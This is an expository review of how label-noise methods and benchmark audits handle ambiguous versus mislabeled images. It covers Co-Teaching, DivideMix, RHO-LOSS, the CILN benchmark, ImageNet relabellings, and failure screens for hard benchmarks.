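Researchers usually look for suspicious labels to train a better classifier, and the right way to treat such a label depends on whether it is a mistake or the image is ambiguous. Suppose a training set contains 100 clear 4s, and a faulty process has recorded 40 of them as 9s. Deleting those 40 labels, or changing them to 4, helps a classifier learn the right answer. Now suppose the set contains 100 similar digits that could each be read as a 4 with probability 0.6 or a 9 with probability 0.4, and careful annotators label 60 of them 4 and 40 of them 9. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest for these digits when the classifier predicts 60/40. Deleting or changing the 9s would train it to predict 4 with certainty, even though none of the 9 labels was a mistake.

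Training on majority labels has the same effect as "correcting" every minority vote, so it gives an idea of what such correction loses. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared it with training on the full vote shares (soft labels), using 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. Accuracy was about the same (78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with soft labels), but soft labels lowered the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the human votes from 0.60 to 0.41, and raised the correlation between the model's entropy and that of the votes from 0.35 to 0.49.

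### Co-Teaching

Most datasets have one label per image, so researchers need another way to decide which labels to trust. Many training methods, like many detectors, trust labels with a low loss, because networks tend to learn shared patterns before exceptions. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found the same order in a simplified network, and *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the low-loss principle as central to a vast number of noisy-label methods.

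Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks side by side. For each small batch of examples, each network picks those with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. The exchange makes it less likely that a network will reinforce its own mistakes. In epoch t, each network keeps the fraction

R(t) = 1 − τ × min(t/10, 1),

where τ is usually set to the noise rate. With 45% noise, the networks therefore keep nearly everything at first and 55% of each batch from the tenth epoch on.

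On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Co-Teaching reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. With 45% of labels changed to one particular other class, Co-Teaching reached 72.6% and ordinary training reached 49.5%.

Whether the method keeps an ambiguous image depends on τ. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 4.9% of labels are corrupted, but 8.8% differ from the reference. A 60/40 digit labelled 9 usually has a much lower loss than a clear 4 labelled 9. With τ at 4.9%, the method would ideally drop the corrupted labels and keep the ambiguous digit. With τ at 8.8%, the benchmark's noise rate, it would also drop about 380 defensible labels, nearly all the second readings in the dataset. The networks would then train on such digits labelled almost only as 4s and become more confident in that label. This would raise the loss of any remaining ambiguous digits labelled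 9, so the method would be even less likely to keep them in later epochs.

Dropping correctly labelled examples may even improve results on ordinary tests. On MNIST with 20% symmetric noise, Han and colleagues found that accuracy was 97.3% when the method dropped 20% of the examples and 99.4% when it dropped 30%. At least a third of the examples dropped at the higher rate must have had correct labels. Most MNIST digits are clear and plentiful, so losing some of them does little harm, and an accuracy score does not penalise a model for being too sure about the unclear ones.

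### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, also use two networks and low loss, but they keep the images whose labels they distrust. After a warm-up on all the data, each epoch works as follows:

1. For each network, the program fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training examples. An example's clean probability, w, is the probability that it belongs to the curve with the lower average loss.
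2. If w is at least 0.5, the example keeps its label for now. Otherwise the method discards the label and treats the image as unlabelled. Each network trains on the division made from the other's losses.
3. For a labelled image, the new target is w × (recorded label) + (1 − w) × (network's prediction). For an unlabelled image, it is the average prediction of both networks.
4. The method sharpens each target by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. It then blends pairs of images and their targets, much as Mixup does.

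If the 60/40 digit labelled 9 falls into the unlabelled group, the networks' prediction of 60/40 replaces its label. This improves the target, since 60/40 is the correct soft label, but sharpening then changes it to 69/31 (the squares, 0.36 and 0.16, rescaled). If the networks learned each new target exactly, a second round of sharpening would give 84/16 and a third 96/4. In real training, other images would slow this drift, but each round would still push in the same direction.

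If the digit instead stays in the labelled group with w = 0.8, its target before sharpening is 0.88 for 9 and 0.12 for 4, and sharpening raises the 0.88 to 0.98. So the method can make the networks too confident in either reading.

Sharpening makes sense for clear images, where a low-confidence prediction usually means that the network needs more training. Li, Socher and Hoi found it essential for good performance. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix reached a peak accuracy of 96.1% with 20% symmetric noise and 94.6% with 50%, compared with peaks of 86.8% and 79.4% for ordinary training. DivideMix also outperformed ordinary training when trained on deliberately ambiguous blended images with a single drawn label, so a method can raise accuracy without distinguishing ambiguous images from wrong labels.

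### RHO-LOSS

Some methods choose examples to make training faster. A simple way is to favour examples with a high loss, since the model still has something to learn from them, but these include many corrupted labels. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed a remedy called RHO-LOSS. They first train a second model, which can be small, on separate held-out data. Its loss on a training example is the "irreducible loss", an estimate of the loss that would remain however much the main model learned from other examples. The score is

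score = current model's loss − irreducible loss.

At each step, the program draws 320 examples and trains on the 32 with the highest scores. The table shows the scores for three kinds of digit.

| Example | Held-out model's probability for the label | Irreducible loss | Score before training (probability 0.1 for every digit) | Score once both models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 labelled 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.29 | 0 |
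| 50/50 digit labelled 4 or 9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Clear 4 labelled 9 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −4.61 | 0 |

The method starts with clear, correctly labelled digits. It can also use the 50/50 digit, but stops prioritising it once the current model has learned the split. Ranking by loss alone would keep selecting this digit, because its loss can't be below 0.69 for both labels.

Unlike Co-Teaching, RHO-LOSS can also restore a reading that the model has started to neglect. If the current model drifts to 90/10 in favour of 4, the score is −0.59 for a copy of the 50/50 digit labelled 4 and 1.61 for one labelled 9. The method therefore selects the copy labelled 9, and training on it moves the model back towards an even split. However, the same scoring rule can favour a corrupted label. If the current model gives the label 9 on the clear 4 a probability of 0.0001, less than the held-out model's 0.001,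 the score rises to 2.30.

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on three kinds of difficult digits. In the first test, they changed 10% of the labels uniformly. In the second, they changed labels in the four most easily confused classes with 50% probability, for example from 2 to 5. In the third, they trained on Ambiguous-MNIST. Choosing examples by loss or gradient size had sped up training on ordinary MNIST but worked worse in all three tests, while RHO-LOSS remained effective. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped, RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy, random selection 85% and selection by high loss 28%.

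These results don't show that the method can tell ambiguity from error. Mindermann and colleagues call an example "noisy" if its label is either incorrect or inherently ambiguous. Their score only estimates whether more training would help, so it doesn't need to separate the two. A clear but unusual picture can have the same irreducible loss as an ambiguous one if the held-out model was trained on few like it. The structured flips can even produce identical scores. If half the 2s are labelled 5 in the held-out data too, a clear 2 should have an irreducible loss of about 0.69, the same as the 50/50 digit.

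### CILN: labels from degraded images

Tests with flipped labels don't change the images, so they can't show how a method performs on errors caused by the image itself. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani introduced CILN (Corruption-Induced Label Noise), which creates label errors by degrading the images (the "corruption" in the name).

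The program takes an image with a known class and degrades it, for example by blurring it or adding fog. Several classifiers then label the degraded image. The four used for CIFAR-10 include two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP. Their average prediction becomes the soft label. For methods that need a hard label, the program uses the label from one classifier, picked at random. The original class is still treated as the correct label, so any other label counts as an error.

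CILN has 90 settings: 45 for CIFAR-10 (15 kinds of degradation at three strengths), 30 for MNIST and 15 for Adult, a tabular dataset. Noise rates on CIFAR-10 range from 8.3% to 75.0%. Islam and colleagues measured how much the soft labels of individual images differ from the average for their class. This difference would be zero if errors depended only on the class, but it was positive in every CIFAR-10 setting. It often fell again at the highest strength, because many badly degraded images receive similar soft labels.

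An optional "clean-start" filter keeps only images that every classifier labelled correctly before degradation. With mild pixelation, the filter lowers the noise rate from 11.7% to 4.1%, so much of the pixelation's apparent effect comes from images that at least one classifier already got wrong. With moderate glass blur, the rate falls only from 64.6% to 61.8%.

The same CILN label can be defensible or corrupted depending on the image it is paired with. Islam and colleagues show a 4 whose open top gradually fills with noise until it resembles a 9. The label 9 may be defensible for the degraded image, but it is wrong for the clean original. They trained classifiers on the degraded images and on the clean originals, using the same labels for both, and always tested them on clean images.

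The next table gives results for training on the clean CIFAR-10 images. PL-IDN is an earlier benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label clean images, so the label errors come from the classifiers.

| Source of the labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
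| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, severe contrast loss | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

Co-Teaching beats ordinary training on both benchmarks up to about 20% noise. It still does on PL-IDN at 48% noise, but on CILN at similar noise rates it falls about 16 points behind. The clean-start filter doesn't eliminate this gap. With Gaussian noise, for example, Co-Teaching reached 46.4% on the filtered images, while ordinary training reached 58.7%.

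The evidence about DivideMix is weaker. DivideMix trails ordinary training by 15 points even on PL-IDN at 11% noise, and by no more than that in the high-noise CILN settings. Li, Socher and Hoi reported large gains, so the training set-up may have suited DivideMix badly. CILN's kind of error alone therefore can't explain its low scores at high noise rates.

Islam and colleagues suggest that wrong labels that fit the degraded picture become easy to learn and so no longer have a high loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because Co-Teaching also fails when trained on the clean pictures, which the labels often don't fit. Their finding that errors in several settings concentrate in one "attractor class" may better explain this failure. Gaussian noise raises the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label show frogs. Training on so many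 frog labels may bias a network towards "frog" early on, which would give the wrong frog labels a low loss. On PL-IDN at high noise, the largest increase for any class was only 8 points.

### Classifier disagreement and human ambiguity

Islam and colleagues used total variation distance to compare CILN's soft labels with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. CILN's labels were closer to the votes than PL-IDN's at every noise level. At low noise, the distance was 0.13 to 0.15 for CILN and 0.18 for PL-IDN. At high noise, it was 0.49 to 0.65 for CILN and 0.74 for PL-IDN. CILN came closest with mild changes in weather, brightness, contrast and compression.

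This comparison is less informative than it looks. About 95% of the CIFAR-10H votes match the reference label, so a dataset that gave every image its reference label with probability 1 would have an average distance of only about 0.05. Mild degradation has a low average distance largely because it changes few labels. The average distance also doesn't show whether the classifiers are unsure about the same images as people. Islam and colleagues caution against treating CIFAR-10H as the truth about how people would label severely degraded images.

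A person could easily make some of these mistakes, such as taking a dog in a low-contrast picture for a black cat. Others seem specific to the classifiers, since people probably wouldn't call a third of all grainy photographs frogs. A study like the one Pavlovic and colleagues ran on Ambiguous-MNIST, with people labelling CILN's degraded pictures, would show which of the dataset's "wrong" labels are defensible.

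### Wrong labels that networks learn easily

Other experiments support the idea that low loss is an unreliable sign of a correct label. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 artificially wrong labels that depended on the image. They sorted these into five groups of 4,000 by how early the network learned them. They then trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one group at a time. Accuracy was lowest with the group the first network had learned earliest.

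A low-loss rule is most likely to keep the wrong labels that the network learns early. One example is an image of an aeroplane above a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". In a separate experiment with 20% noise, the network placed 54% of the images with early-learned wrong labels closer to the wrong class than to the right one, compared with 5% of the images with other wrong labels.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the model to check the examples learned early in training. It removes an example if the later model confidently predicts another class, the recorded label has a high loss, and small changes to the image barely affect that loss. The confidence requirement should protect many ambiguous images. If a digit is labelled 9 and the model gives 60% to another class and 40% to 9, it disagrees with the label, but not confidently. This protection disappears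 if training has already made the model overconfident.

Human errors can be easy to learn too. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied one of the single-annotator label sets in CIFAR-10N. They measured memorisation as

P(model predicts the label after training on the example) − P(model predicts the label after training without it).

To estimate the two probabilities, they trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the examples under study. They repeated this for artificial errors with the same transition matrix.

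A low score can mean either that the network learned the label from other examples, in which case both probabilities are high, or that it never learned the label, in which case both are low. The artificial errors often had two low probabilities, while more of the human errors had two high ones. For example, a cluster of similar deer pictures was labeled "horse", so a network could learn to call such a deer a horse without having seen that particular picture.

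This is a problem for any method that uses other examples to check a label. RHO-LOSS might fail in the same way if the same annotators labelled its held-out data, because the model trained on that data would also predict "horse" and the irreducible loss would be low.

But a label that a network learns without memorisation could be either a mistake that many annotators share or a reading that many similar images support. The score can also differ greatly between two defensible labels for the same image. If every network learns the 60/40 split between 4 and 9 for a digit, they all rank 4 first. They then have to memorise the label 9, as they would a random error, but not the label 4.

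Lim and colleagues used their findings to build artificial noise that changes the labels of whole clusters of similar images. They compared it with noise near a classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier has trouble separating two classes. At 35% noise on CIFAR-10, the methods they tested scored 4.5 to 9.0 points lower with clustered noise than with boundary noise. At their higher noise level, the gap grew to between 13.9 and 30.1 points.

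Networks still seem to memorise many human errors. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures how widely the training signals from different examples spread. This spread rises and then collapses as a network memorises randomly flipped labels, and a similar pattern appeared with CIFAR-10N's human labels. For much of training, the spread was larger for labels that differed from the reference than for those that matched it. This result is an average over all the differing labels, so it doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues' finding that networks learn some of them without memorisation.

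### Sets of plausible classes

A method can keep a suspicious label and add an alternative, rather than deleting or replacing the label. In *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023) treat the recorded label as plausible, along with any other class whose predicted probability reaches a threshold β. The remaining classes together may have a probability of at most α, a small value. The loss is zero if the model's prediction meets these conditions. Otherwise, it is the KL divergence from a nearby distribution that meets them. They suggest lowering β during training, as the model's predictions become more reliable.

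Suppose β is 0.5. For a clear 4 wrongly labelled 9, a good model gives 4 a probability near 1, so the set becomes {4, 9}. Predicting 4 then adds no loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorise the 9. For the 60/40 digit labelled 9, the set is also {4, 9}, and a 60/40 prediction adds no loss.

If the same digit is labelled 4, however, the 9 falls below the threshold and the set is {4}. The model then has to become more confident in 4 to reduce its loss. Copies labelled 9 don't counteract this, so the prediction is likely to drift away from 60/40. Lowering β to 0.3 would give both copies the set {4, 9}, but then predictions of 50/50 and 99/1 would also have zero loss. The set keeps the second reading but doesn't record how strongly the image supports it. It also can't show whether the 9 is a defensible label or a corrupted one that the method has kept.

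Lienen and Hüllermeier compared the method with others on ordinary accuracy. ELR, one of the stronger methods in their comparison, stores extra information about each training example.

| Training labels | Ordinary training | Sets of plausible classes | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 88.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 64.9% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | 55.0% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
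| CIFAR-10, 75% symmetric noise | 30.0% | 48.1% | 72.6% |

The method improves greatly on ordinary training without storing anything extra, but it becomes less reliable when most labels are wrong. At 75% noise, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. These scores count only the model's first choice, so they don't measure whether its sets match the answers people would accept.

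*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) builds on Lienen and Hüllermeier's earlier work to turn soft labels into sets. It keeps the probability of the most supported class as a minimum and doesn't specify how the remaining probability is divided. If 60% of people call a picture a deer, 38% a horse and 2% a ship, the training target becomes "at least 60% deer". The model no longer has to reproduce the 2%, which may be slips. But a prediction of 60% deer and 40% ship would satisfy the target as well as 60% deer and 40% horse, so the target loses the evidence that "horse" is a common second reading.

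## Audits of benchmark test sets

A wrong label in a test set makes a classifier's correct answer count as a mistake. To find out how often this happens, researchers choose images from the test set, at random or with a label-error detector, ask people to re-examine them, and compare the new answers with the recorded labels. For some images, people confirm that the recorded label is the only right answer. The rest fall into four groups: a different class is right, several classes are right, none of the available classes is right, or people can't agree.

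Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five online workers review each flagged example. For the two largest datasets, workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. The workers saw the recorded class and the class that a model rated more likely, and chose the first, the second, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the recorded class alone.

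| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged labels | 100 | 275 | 2,235 | 5,440 |
| Recorded label upheld | 85 | 221 | 1,650 | 2,524 |
| Majority for the other class | 10 | 18 | 318 | 1,428 |
| Majority for both | 0 | 0 | 20 | 597 |
| Majority for neither | 3 | 4 | 37 | 293 |
| No majority | 2 | 32 | 210 | 598 |
| Reported error rate | 0.15% | 0.54% | 5.85% | 5.83% |

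The ImageNet figures are for its validation set, which most researchers use as a test set.

The reported error rates include many defensible labels. One of the 597 ImageNet images in the "both" row shows a mantis on a fence and is labeled "mantis". The "no majority" row includes an MNIST digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Without these two rows, ImageNet's error rate falls from 5.8% to 3.4%. On CIFAR-10, the workers reached no majority on more than half of the 54 reported errors.

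The audit also missed errors, because people checked only the flagged images. To estimate how many, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others, which suggests that nearly 20% of the set has label errors. But on more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, the experts chose "both", meaning that the image showed two classes and the original label was defensible. If the reviewed images are typical, about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and another 9% or 10% are defensible labels on images of this kind.

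### A ranking that reverses on the corrected images

Correcting or removing the label errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the 1,428 images for which the workers preferred another class, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the patterns in labelling errors better, which raises their scores on test labels with the same errors.

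The comparison itself causes part of the reversal, because a prediction can't match both the original and the corrected label. A model that often matches the original label therefore has fewer chances to match the corrected one. A ResNet-50 also produced the flags and suggested corrections, which may favour similar networks.

Mislabeled images make up only 2.9% of the ImageNet test set once images without a single agreed label are removed. If that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would score higher than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The overall ranking of models is therefore fairly reliable on ImageNet, but it might not be on a dataset with more label errors.

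### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and asked people whether each resulting picture showed that class. People may accept a label shown alone, even if they would prefer another class from the list. In this way, a picture of a school bus was labeled "passenger car" and one of a feather boa was labeled "quill".

A later audit, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), asked five people whether models' predictions for misclassified images were "relevant". This question can reveal a second valid label, such as "wing" for a picture labelled "airliner", but it doesn't test whether "airliner" is correct.

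Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used models to propose classes for every validation image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which was the case for about half of the images. Five people reviewed each remaining image, seeing up to eight classes at a time. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that a class was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model combined their answers, allowing for each person's estimated error rate. The resulting sets of labels are called ReaL ("Reassessed Labels").

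Two other groups relabelled parts of the validation set in 2020. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 images and found that about a fifth had more than one valid label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) covered 10,000 images.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) introduces ReImageNet, which relabels all 50,000 images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object from an ImageNet class that a viewer would notice immediately. They worked on groups of related classes, studied the pictures in each class before labelling them, and could see model suggestions.

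| Relabelling | Images | What people did | Original label wrong | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Marked classes as correct or unclear | 5% | 18% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | Several people labelled each image | 18% | 22% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | Judged classes proposed by models | 16% | 15% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | Boxed the objects they noticed at once | 12% | 33% |

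The "wrong" column includes images with no valid class. Its values in the first two rows are calculated from counts that Volkov and colleagues give. The projects in those two rows covered only some of the images, so the choice of images may explain part of the difference.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. ReaL asked people to be 95% sure, so someone who can't tell two species of snake apart should answer "maybe" to both, and the picture may end up with no valid class, as 6% of images did. For animals, Beyer and colleagues partly compensated by counting the original label as a sixth vote. ReaL also can't find an error if all the models' predictions match the wrong label.

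ReImageNet's annotators at first had to label every visible object. They zoomed in on socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surrounding scene. The number of labels depended on how hard each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues limited the task to objects that stand out. They attribute the high share of images with several labels partly to the earlier rule. Under the new rule, an original label can count as wrong if it names something present but easy to overlook.

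The measured error rate depends on how each class is defined. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" officially means a spike of grain, but most of its images show corn. Volkov and colleagues preferred to revise such definitions to fit the images. If they had kept the official definition, many of those labels would have counted as wrong. They also gave some single objects several labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool" for a woollen cardigan, so not all of the 33% of images with several labels show several objects.

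Some images remain unclear even after careful study. Volkov and colleagues show two pictures of white cream on skin. They used the setting to label one as body paint and the other as sunscreen, but acknowledge that either label could fit either picture.

### What failure screens keep

Failure screens are meant to keep hard images that models misclassify, but a correct prediction also counts as a failure if the image's label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how many mislabeled images these screens collect.

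Guo ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and applied 482 screens based on 66 of them, all trained with ImageNet labels. The screens varied in how many models had to fail on an image, from one to many, and some gave each model several attempts on different crops. Guo checked the labels of the images that the screens kept against ReImageNet. A label counted as wrong if neither its class nor a duplicate of that class was among the boxed objects. Guo set aside the 2% of images that the annotators were unsure about.

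| | All images | Images that all 66 models miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 11.1% | 61% |
| Correct label, several labelled objects | 30% | 26% |
| Correct label, one labelled object | 59% | 13% |

The last column covers 1,833 images. Of those with a correct label, 67% show several objects, compared with about 34% in the whole set. The strictest screen therefore raises the share of both wrong labels and images with more than one defensible label.

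For 71% of the surviving images, at least one of the 66 models named a class that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. Only 11% were the kind of image that someone building a hard benchmark would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object for which no model named a class that was present.

A strict screen works much like a detector. Guo also ranked the images by the models' average confidence in the recorded label and selected the lowest-ranked ones, as many as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77% of them.

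### The survival formula

The share of wrong labels among the surviving images follows from three other quantities:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. The result, θ, is the share of surviving images that have a wrong label. θ is higher than π when wrongly labelled images are more likely to survive than images in general.

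If only one ResNet-50 has to fail, the screen keeps 23.5% of the images, including about 59% of those with wrong labels. Wrongly labelled images then make up 0.111 × 0.59 / 0.235, or 28%, of the images kept. If all 66 models must fail, the screen keeps only 3.7% of the images, including about 21% of those with wrong labels, and the wrongly labelled share rises to roughly 61%. It rises because the extra models remove correctly labelled images much faster than wrongly labelled ones, reducing the proportion of correctly labelled images kept from 19% to 1.6%.

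To predict θ for a new screen, Guo needed a way to estimate c from f. The fitted rule is

log c = a + β log f,

where a and β are constants estimated from the 66 models' screens. Substituting it into the survival formula gives θ = πeᵃf^(β−1), with a maximum of 1. For screens that require more models to fail, a is 0.389 and β is 0.581. Each time the share of survivors halves, θ is then multiplied by 2^(1−0.581), or 1.34. The factor is 1.49 if the screen instead gives one model more attempts.

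Guo tested the curve on a copy of the screen used to build ImageNet-D, a benchmark of computer-generated images. The screen keeps an image only if four models misclassify it. The copy kept 10.8% of the validation images. The curve predicted that 41.5% of these would have wrong labels, and the measured share was 41.4%. Across 394 screens built from 36 models that Guo hadn't used to fit the curve, the average error was 2.4 percentage points. But the fit had used the same images and relabelling, so this mainly shows that the curve works for new models.

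### Where the curve fails

On CIFAR-10, Guo counted a label as wrong if another class received the most votes in CIFAR-10H. By this rule, only 0.8% of the images have wrong labels, but they make up about half of the images that remain after the strictest screens. The curve predicts a smaller share, with an average error of 10.1 points.

A screen that keeps only images a model misclassifies in all eight attempts is 12.3 times as likely to keep a wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 image as a correctly labelled one, compared with 5.8 times on ImageNet. Guo suggests that models rarely misclassify correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so almost none of them remain. However, the samples are small, and one screen kept only 13 images, seven of which had labels counted as wrong. Some of those labels may be defensible, because an original label chosen by 45% of people would count as wrong if 50% chose one other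 class.

The curve instead overestimates the share of wrong labels for ImageNet-A, a benchmark of web photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes. The benchmark contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified when choosing only among those 200 classes. Guo applied the main part of this filter to the validation images of the same classes, and only 2.3% remained. The curve predicted that 60.4% of them would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%.

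The restricted list of answers explains most of this gap. A model that would normally mistake a picture for one of the other 800 classes can't, and may give the recorded label instead. This happens about equally often with correctly and wrongly labelled images, so fewer images survive but the share of wrong labels hardly changes. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four points of the prediction.

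Guo also tried ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer pictures collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) provided the new labels. Of the 726 pictures that all 66 models missed, 67% had wrong labels, compared with the 46% that the curve had predicted.

The same curve can predict disagreement between people. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, with each question answered by ten people. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions and for 66% of those that all six tested models failed. The curve predicted the share of disputed answers with an average error of 1.6 points. A match with the curve doesn't show that a screen is finding mistakes, since a disputed answer may be correct.

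### Published hard benchmarks

About half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images, comes from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images to images with a clear decision in ImageNet's relabelling. For 32% of them, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. The benchmark's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

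Guo found no sign of extra errors in ImageNet-A. One person checked 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers and judged the label wrong in 10% of the 140 clear cases, about the same rate as in ImageNet. After the screen, people had selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many wrong labels. But the other 60 images were too unclear to judge, so the true share of wrong labels among the 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

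### How far the relabellings agree

Guo's percentages depend on which relabelling is taken as correct. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. They would agree on about 77% even if each marked as many labels wrong as it does now but chose them at random, because both mark most labels as right.

| | ReaL: original label right | ReaL: original label wrong |
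|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet: original label right | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| ReImageNet: original label wrong | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Six percent of the original labels are wrong according to both relabellings, and 20% are wrong according to at least one. Some of the disputed labels are probably borderline cases, while others reflect differences in the questions or mistakes by the new annotators.

Guo's main result doesn't depend on which relabelling is used. Of the images that all 66 models miss, 69% have wrong labels according to ReaL and 61% according to ReImageNet. The choice matters more for finding genuinely hard pictures, because the two relabellings agree on only 41 of the images as correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

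### Ambiguity and images of intermediate difficulty

Wrong labels and multiple objects are common among the images that every model misses, but this doesn't mean ambiguity explains why models disagree on other images. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models on ImageNet. They called 46.0% of the images "trivial" because at least 10 models were right, and 11.5% "impossible" because at least 10 were wrong. The models divided more evenly on the remaining 42.5%.

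If ambiguity caused the models to disagree, people should also disagree more often about these in-between images. Meding and colleagues found little sign of this in the answers Northcutt and colleagues had collected. At least one of the five workers disagreed with the others on 9% of the in-between images, compared with 8.8% of all images. In a separate experiment, four people gave the same answer for 85% of 607 in-between images.

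The first comparison probably misses many ambiguous images because it counts every unflagged image as unambiguous. Northcutt's experts later found two valid labels on about 9% of such images. The 85% figure is hard to interpret without a matching figure for trivial images. The evidence is therefore weak, and it does not support the idea that ambiguity is the main reason models disagree.

Ambiguity seems to matter more for the hardest images. Meding and colleagues asked eight people about trivial, in-between and impossible images. After they removed known label errors, the models' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. Unusual views had a similar effect, with accuracy of 61% on normal views and 34% on very odd ones.

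### One reference label or an answer set

Top-1 accuracy gives a model credit only for the reference label, while answer-set scoring accepts any class in the set. Researchers exclude images with an empty answer set but differ on some details. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for example, also accepts classes marked "unclear" and averages the accuracy of each class.

When an image shows several objects but has only one reference label, a model can score higher by guessing which object was labelled. In ReaL, 87% of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, and most also show a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a model choosing at random among the valid classes would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models in 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time. These models had apparently learned clues to which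 class was used as the label. Such clues may exist because searches for "desktop computer" and "monitor" return different kinds of picture.

Accepting a set of answers for each image reduces the benefit of guessing which valid label the benchmark chose. Each additional point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. For example, Noisy Student scored 0.83 points higher than BiT-L on the original labels but just 0.01 points higher on ReaL.

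Volkov and colleagues made the same comparison with ReImageNet on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The first five models in the table are image classifiers, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that can also process images.

| Model | Original label | Answer set | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 |
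| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |

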